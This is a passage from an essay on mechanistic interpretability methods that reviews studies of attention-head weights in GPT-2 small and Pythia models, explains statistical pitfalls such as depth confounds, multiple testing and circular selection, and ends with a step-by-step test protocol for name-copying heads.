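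The direction of L11H7 has a near-zero mask even though it adds a large and nearly constant push towards feminine words on every prompt. Masking replaces the direction's value with the one from the corrupted prompt, which is almost the same, so the push remains. Setting the singular value to zero would remove the push and might change the model's predictions considerably. Whether a direction counts as important depends on what replaces it, as with whole heads.

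Ahmad and colleagues then tested the gender directions by replacing their values with the averages from prompts of the opposite gender. They also scaled the resulting change by various factors. The flip rates below cover the prompts on which the model originally predicted the right pronoun.

| Multiplier | "He" prompts: logit difference | "He" prompts: flipped | "She" prompts: logit difference | "She" prompts: flipped |
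|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The first intervention is the informative one because it uses values that the directions actually take. It reversed most of the "he" predictions. It reversed few of the "she" predictions, but it removed nearly two thirds of the logit difference on those prompts. The directions therefore account for a substantial part of the choice of pronoun. Reversing all the predictions on both kinds of prompt required multiplying the change, and at a factor of 20 the logit difference was far outside its normal range. A vector that large would change the pronoun even if the model normally made little use of its direction.

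### The directions that make a head attend

The inhibition channel explains one input to a name mover's attention. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked more generally which QK directions produce a given attention score. With the biases included, the score that position i gives to position j is a sum of 64 terms, σ_k (x_iᵀu_k)(v_kᵀx_j). They set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and treat the rest as the signal. If the terms were 10, 6, 3, 1, −2 and −2, the last four would sum to zero, and the first two would make up the whole score of 16.

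On IOI prompts, the signal usually consisted of 20 or fewer directions, and often just two or three. The number of directions fit each head's role. L4H11 relied mainly on one direction to find the previous token, L8H6 repeatedly used the same six or so, and L3H0 needed a broad set to detect whether two tokens were identical. When a head attended strongly to a token, it used completely different directions from those it used when it did not.

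The small counts are less impressive than they seem, because the rule tends to produce small counts even from random terms. If the 64 terms were random draws centred on zero, and their total were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would typically pick only four or five. The recurrence of the same directions across 256 prompts is more significant, because random terms would not produce it.

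Franco and Crovella tested the signals by taking the part of an earlier head's output that lies along a later head's signal directions, and either subtracting it from the residual stream or adding it a second time. Subtracting it lowered the IOI logit difference in almost every connection they tested, and adding it generally raised the difference. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with the same number of directions chosen at random from the rest of the later head's QK matrix. This control matches the number of directions but not their strength or the size of the change.

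The changes were very small. When an edit altered only the later head's input, the vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, and their lengths typically differed by less than 1%. The damage is therefore unlikely to have come from pushing the model into an unusual state, which is a much greater risk with zero ablation or a twentyfold multiplier.

These experiments edit the signal that a head reads, not its weights, and the relevant directions depend on the input. The weights supply 64 possible directions, but finding which ones are responsible for a particular score requires running the model. Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, identified their channels from the weights, after using earlier experiments to choose which heads to examine.

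In a follow-up, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) make the method more rigorous by identifying signals with a provable causal relationship to a head's attention pattern. They use these signals to find a circuit for an individual prompt in a single run of the model. However, a signal that causes a head to attend to a token doesn't necessarily affect the model's behaviour, because the head may still write nothing that affects the answer.

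### Returning query and key weights to the start of training

Another way to test the QK matrix is to undo its training. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this in *Start Making Sense(s)* with two Pythia models, whose intermediate training versions are public. They studied how the models distinguish senses of ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each of 504 sentence pairs, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. They calculated R², the share of the variation in human judgements of relatedness that these distances explain. R² was only 0.15 for the final version of Pythia-14M, compared with 0.524 for Pythia-410M.

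In Pythia-14M, two of the four heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly to the disambiguating word at about the time R² rose. Rivière and Trott edited these heads in two ways. One edit set the query and key matrices to zero, so the attention scores no longer depended on the words. The other reset both matrices to the values they had after the first training step, so the scores still depended on the input but lacked the structure the head had learned. Both edits leave the OV matrix unchanged, so they separate where the head attends from what it writes, which whole-head ablation can't do.

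The other two heads in layer 3 served as controls. Across training, zeroing the QK weights of the selected heads lowered R² in that layer by 0.03 more than zeroing those of the controls, and resetting them lowered it by 0.05 more. As a share of the unedited model's R², these differences were 21 and 33 percentage points. The learned QK weights of the selected heads therefore matter for this task, and the difference appeared with both edits. Depth can't explain it, since the controls come from the same layer. But both edits removed all of the learned QK structure together, so the effect can't be attributed to a particular direction or spectral property.

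The results for Pythia-410M were very different. Rivière and Trott chose the six heads that attended most consistently to disambiguating words across several sentence forms, and matched each with a control from the same layer. Their attention patterns made these heads better candidates than those in the smaller model, whose behaviour often changed when the disambiguating word moved or became a different part of speech. Yet both edits lowered the average R² across layers by only 0.001 more than the same edits to the controls, and had no detectable extra effect in the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads among the model's 384 overlap in function with the edited ones. If so, learned QK structure can direct a head's attention to the right word without making that head important to the model's final representation.

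## How can selection make irrelevant structure look like an explanation?

Selecting heads by ablation before examining their weights can make those weights look different from other heads' weights, even if the difference has nothing to do with the behaviour. This difference can be hard to distinguish from a genuine weight signature, but each common error has a remedy.

### Comparing heads from different layers

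In a hypothetical model with 12 layers of 12 heads, every OV matrix has an effective rank of 50 in the first nine layers and 40 in the last three. A researcher selects the ten heads with the largest ablation effects, and eight of them are in the last three layers. Their mean effective rank is (8 × 40 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 42. The mean of the other 134 heads is (28 × 40 + 106 × 50) / 134, or about 47.9. The selected heads appear to have unusually low effective rank, yet each has the same value as every other head in its layer.

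An ordinary permutation test would not reveal the mistake. The test moves the label "selected" to ten random heads, recalculates the gap between the two means, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. Here a gap of 5.9 requires at least eight of the ten random heads to come from the last three layers, which happens about once in 4,000 shuffles. The difference would therefore be highly significant, but only because the selected heads are late.

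The remedy is to shuffle the labels within layers. If layer 10 contains three selected heads, every shuffle labels three of its 12 heads as selected. In the invented case, each shuffle produces the same two means, 42 and 47.9, so depth accounts for the entire gap and the p-value is 1. The method can still detect real differences. If each selected head had an effective rank 2 below the rest of its layer, the raw gap would be 7.9, and comparing heads within layers would show that only 2 of it came from the heads themselves.

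Biologists call a similar error pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In the invented model, the 144 heads provide at most 12 independent observations of effective rank, one for each layer. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends testing any proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already includes the known facts. Depth is one of those facts for attention heads, and shuffling within layers builds it into the benchmark.

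The method is limited when few heads are selected, because there are few possible arrangements. For the three name movers of GPT-2 small, there are only 66 × 12 = 792 ways to choose two heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10. The method also can't detect a property that matters but is shared by every head in a layer. If every late head needed a low effective rank to function, the selected heads would not differ from the others in their layers. A negative result therefore means that the property predicts no more than depth does.

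Studies of weights still rarely compare heads within a layer, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did so for induction heads, and Huang used same-layer controls for ablation effects.

### Trying many measures

If a researcher runs independent tests of 20 properties at the 5% level and none of the properties matters, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

An analysis can easily reach 20 tests. The Frobenius norm, the top ratio, the participation ratio and the two versions of effective rank make five measures. Applying them to both the QK and the OV matrix makes ten tests, and comparing first the top five heads and then the top ten makes 20. These tests overlap because they reuse the same singular values and many of the same heads, so the true probability of at least one false positive is below the 64% for 20 independent tests, but still well above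 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must have a p-value below 0.0025. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. A better method is to calculate all 20 gaps in every within-layer shuffle, divide each by its own standard deviation, and record the largest. The researcher then compares the largest real gap with these recorded values, which account for the overlap.

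Either correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including the informal ones. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate for months between preliminary plots and statistics, until they no longer know which came first. Someone who plots ten spectral measures and formally tests only the most promising one has in effect run ten tests.

In a famous 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all of its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the main directions in the model's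 activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05), although the model had learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and expect that including it would remove these correlations.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew attention to a related problem in neuroscience in 2009. They called it circular analysis, or double dipping, because researchers use the same data first to select what to study and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after some manipulation. If researchers then divide the neurons by their firing rate before the manipulation, the rates that started low seem to have increased and those that started high seem to have decreased. This can happen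 by chance alone, because a neuron with an unusually low first reading will probably have a more typical second one.

Ablation rankings have the same weakness, and measuring the selected heads again on new prompts corrects it. Weight measures also need a check, but new prompts can't provide it, because a head's singular values don't depend on the prompt. Suppose a researcher notices that four of five selected heads have a high top ratio, and then tests whether selected heads have a high top ratio. The result will be the same on any set of prompts that selects the same heads. A fair test needs heads that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

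Training a model again with a different random seed can show that a supposed signature of certain heads only reflects their position. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds, and the models learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. The heads it identified were all in the last three of the eight layers in five runs, but all in the first layer in the other run. A supposed signature of these heads that only reflected late position would fit the five runs and fail in the other.

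Weights and ablation effects are also linked, which makes some differences almost inevitable. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, a study of brain recordings, argues that selecting on one measure and testing another is circular only if the second measure also carries the information used for selection. An attention head's weights and ablation effect are linked because its singular values multiply its first-order ablation effect.

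Suppose half of a layer's OV matrices are twice as strong as the others, and every head's alignment with the task is due to chance. A head's effect is then its strength, 1 or 2, times a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If a researcher selects heads with an effect above 2, a strong head is selected when its draw is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time, while a weak head's draw must be above 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Strong heads are therefore about seven times as likely to be selected, even though training has not adapted any of them to the task.

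In this example, neither new prompts nor shuffling within layers would remove the difference in norm. Comparing tasks would reveal the problem, because heads selected for an unrelated task would also tend to have large norms.

Another way to avoid circularity is not to select at all. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, analysed connections across the whole brain instead of only those between the most active regions. The regions with increased activity were almost absent from the networks it found, so analysing only those regions would have produced very different results. For attention heads, this means calculating the weight measure for every head, as MAPS does.

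### Finding singular vectors that fit a role

A researcher who has already decided that a head moves names will often look for names among the tokens that its singular vectors promote. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 output directions, and each gives two lists of top tokens, one for each sign. Suppose a list looks name-related by chance 1% of the time. If the 128 lists were independent, the chance of finding at least one such list would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. The researcher might then present that direction as the mechanism and omit the other 63.

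The researcher can also adjust the definition of a head's role to fit what they find. A list that contains "Mary", "London" and "Friday" might count as names for one head and as capitalised words for another. The researcher should fix a list of names and a numerical score before looking at any direction, then apply the score to every direction of every head in the layer. If human judges or a language model label the directions, the researcher should not tell them which heads the ablation selected.

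It also helps to test the head's directions against a role the head is not thought to have. If they match place names as well as they match first names, the original match was not specific to first names. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends avoiding cherry-picking by evaluating on random or complete samples and reporting the negative cases. It also warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

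Even a well-chosen score needs a baseline, because GPT-4o found a recognisable pattern in most of the heads it examined for MAPS.

### Untrained models and random circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a system that is known not to contain the mechanism. If the analysis still finds the mechanism there, finding it in the trained model is not good evidence. Correcting for multiple tests is enough to handle the correlations in random BERT. A harder problem arises when a result is much better than chance but no better than one from a random network. For example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of random BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, because random weights don't destroy all the information in the input.

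*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harder problem. It studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model read text that activated a feature, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other text activated it. A high score on this test is meant to show that the feature is interpretable.

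Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions in which they had replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, but the scores of the trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped. Scores were close to chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding, so the procedure does not give high scores to everything. Random networks apparently preserve enough of the structure of text for many features to have simple explanations.

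A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random versions. Features in the random versions mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A weight signature may likewise describe something real that training did not produce. The copying score distinguishes trained from untrained models better than the autoencoder scores do, because Elhage and colleagues found no tendency to copy in their models before training.

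The kind of randomisation matters too. On several measures, Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the models at the start of training did. They suggest that this is because re-randomising preserved the size of the weights. For heads, each baseline removes a different kind of structure:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
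|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | The architecture | Everything learned |
| Random weights with each matrix's mean and variance | The overall scale of each matrix | Learned directions and spectra |
| Each head's OV matrix with randomly rotated inputs and outputs | All of its singular values | The learned link between inputs and outputs |
| Labels shuffled within layers | All weights and the number of selected heads per layer | The link between weights and importance |

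To test the claim that name movers copy names, a researcher could use the rotated matrices as a baseline, since they are just as strong as the originals but no longer copy. This baseline can't test a claim about effective rank, because rotation doesn't change it. Comparison with an untrained model can show that training created a property, but it can't show that important heads have more of that property than other heads.

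The number of random versions limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of B random versions matches the real result, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. A researcher who has tried 20 measures and applies the Bonferroni correction would need at least 399.

Random circuits are another useful baseline. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, including those for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small. Their three strict tests ask the following:

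- Does the circuit outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it?
- Is the performance of what remains after removing the circuit unrelated to the full model's performance?
- Does every connection in the circuit matter more than a connection added at random?

Two circuits that researchers built by hand into small transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small trained transformer passed the last two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the last. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the full model. If some heads belong to a published circuit only through such connections, averaging a weight property over every head in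 the circuit will dilute any real signature.

A more lenient test compares a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, it must match the full model more closely than at least 96 of them do, the number needed for a win rate significantly above 90%. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many connections as the full model, so they are far from arbitrary, although they failed the strict tests.

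The choice of random circuits can also affect the result of the comparison. Removing the documentation circuit did significantly more harm than removing random connections from the rest of the model, but not more than removing random connections from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more harm than removing everything when Shi and colleagues replaced the missing values with those from a slightly altered prompt, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

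### Letting structure choose the heads

Many of these problems are easier to control if researchers select heads by their structure and then test them with ablation. A head with an impressive structure but no causal importance counts as a failed prediction, whereas a study that starts from ablation would never examine it. Two recent studies follow this order, though both measure structure in activations instead of weights.

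*Spectral Probe-Circuits* proceeds in three steps:

1. Collect each head's outputs on the task's prompts at many points in training and calculate their effective rank. Heads whose outputs vary in many directions for much of training rank highest.
2. Keep the heads with the right attention pattern. An induction head, for example, must pay at least 50 times as much attention to the correct position as it would if it spread its attention evenly. In a text of 256 tokens, this means about 20% of its attention.
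3. Ablate the remaining heads together. Compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers, and with that from ablating every head in those layers.

In one test, the study skipped the second step and ablated the six heads that ranked highest by effective rank. The model had 124 million parameters and the same layout as GPT-2 small, but was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Accuracy on an artificial induction task fell from 16.1% to 0.85%, whereas ablating the control heads reduced it to 10.6%. The paper describes the first drop as about four times as large as the second, but by these figures it is about 2.8 times as large. Only three of the six heads were induction heads. Ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for any of the other three.

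Effective rank, a general measure of structure, was a poorer guide to which heads mattered in Pythia 410M. The study searched for the pattern that induction requires and found 11 heads where it was strong. Ablating all 11 reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero, but only three of them were among the 30 heads that ranked highest by effective rank. Ablating the top six heads by effective rank left accuracy at 2.1%.

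The method also missed important heads in one of the six small models, which the study discovered only by comparing runs. Ablating the four heads it identified in that model lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Ablating four first-layer heads, which it had identified only in a different run, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 0.251.

One of the study's control experiments shows why a single random set is not enough. In Pythia 1B, ablating one random set of heads from the same layers raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Accuracy with eight more random sets averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.3%. The study found no consistent reason for these increases.

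In a second study, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same inputs. For each input, Xu recorded whether each head's largest attention weight was above or below that head's median, then used a statistical model to find heads whose states depend on each other. To test a promising group, Xu ablated it and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. This test, which Xu called closure, measured the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token.

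Xu applied the test to groups from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on artificial induction sequences and natural text, and all four groups passed. The largest effect on accuracy was in OLMo 1B on natural text, where ablating ten heads reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. However, all ten heads are in the first two layers, and the general protocol allows controls from any layer, so the result may partly reflect how much early layers matter.

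The other tests give some reason to take this seriously. The groups' effects were only 1.2 to 2.7 standard deviations from the control average on the artificial sequences, where the controls came from the same layers, but up to 52.5 on natural text. Natural text may show the groups' importance more clearly, but the change of controls makes the two sets of results hard to compare. Five control groups also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and they can't produce a p-value below 1/6.

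Xu's most informative result shows that a structure can pass a careful statistical baseline without helping the model. Xu studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Xu divided the inputs by which subnetworks they used and found groups of heads that matched known attention patterns. The match was 3.05 standard deviations better than the average for random divisions of the inputs, and none of ten random divisions equalled it. Yet ablating the chosen group of 22 heads lowered the model's loss, by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 on the others.

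Xu also tracked attention patterns and effective rank through training. Early in Pythia 1B's training, the heads that end up attending to the previous token already did so strongly, and their outputs had an effective rank of 32, but ablating them did no harm. Early in OLMo 1B's training, by contrast, the heads that later attend to the first token did not yet favour it, but ablating them already lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads.

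Neither study completely avoids circularity. Xu used the same 2,000 examples to find each group and to test it, and used known attention patterns to choose among the possible groupings. The effective rank in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is computed without labels, but from outputs on the task's own prompts. A measure taken from the weights alone would avoid this particular overlap.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a stricter design called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data, edits the network to check the mechanism, and then tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud tried the design on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet the thresholds set in advance. For the mechanism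 under study, blind predictions on 300 new networks had 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall.

The high rejection rate suggests that many plausible mechanisms might fail if researchers always committed to their predictions. But Bugaud's method needs many new networks, which are easy to obtain for small recurrent networks and expensive for language models. The results also don't show how often hypotheses about attention heads would survive the same test.

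### A protocol for GPT-2 small

The following design tests whether name copying in the OV matrix predicts how important a head is for repeating a name. A typical prompt is "The winner was Mary. The prize went to", and a matching prompt replaces "Mary" with "Susan". The metric is the logit of the name in the prompt minus the logit of the name in the matching prompt.

1. **Register the plan.** Before calculating anything, write down the score, the prompts, the kinds of ablation and the threshold for success. Check that the model prefers the right name on at least 90% of the prompts.
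2. **Score the heads.** Fold the layer normalisation gains into the weights. Take 200 names that are single tokens, and pass the first MLP's output for each through every head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head's score is the average logit it gives to the name it receives, minus the average logit it gives to the other 199. Leave out layer 0, because its heads run before the first MLP.
3. **Choose the heads.** Take the highest-scoring head in each of the other 11 layers.
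4. **Ablate every head.** Ablate all 132 heads one at a time on 500 prompts, first with the head's average output and then with its output on the matching prompt. Within each layer, rank the heads from 1 (most damage) to 12.
5. **Test the ranks.** If the score is uninformative, the chosen heads will have an average rank of about 6.5. An average below about 4.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Obtain the exact p-value by choosing one random head per layer 10,000 times. Require both kinds of ablation to pass, so that trying two does not increase the risk of a false positive.
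6. **Ablate the chosen heads together.** Compare the damage with that from 1,000 random sets that also have one head in each layer. This can reveal heads that seem unimportant alone because they back each other up.
7. **Rotate the matrices.** Apply random rotations to the inputs and outputs of every OV matrix, recalculate the scores, and choose new heads. Look up their ranks in the existing ablation results, and repeat this 1,000 times.
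8. **Use a second task.** Repeat the ablations on the greater-than task, which GPT-2 small performs well. The chosen heads should rank clearly higher on the name task.
9. **Edit the weights.** Remove the five singular directions that contribute most to each chosen head's score. Compare the damage with that from removing other directions of the same head that change its output by a similar amount.
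10. **Repeat the study elsewhere.** Apply the same plan without changes to the 124-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb, and publish the result whatever it is.

The rotations control for the strength of the heads. A rotated OV matrix no longer copies, but if it is strong, it is still more likely to get a high score by chance. If the heads chosen after rotation rank almost as high as the original ones, the strength of the OV matrices accounts for most of the result. If only the test on the second task fails, the score probably identifies heads that are important in general.

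The test of ranks has limited power because it uses only 11 heads. If the true average rank were 4, the test would detect the difference roughly three quarters of the time, so a single negative result would not rule out a moderate tendency. The second model would help with this, and it would also provide a fairer test because researchers already know which heads in GPT-2 small copy names.
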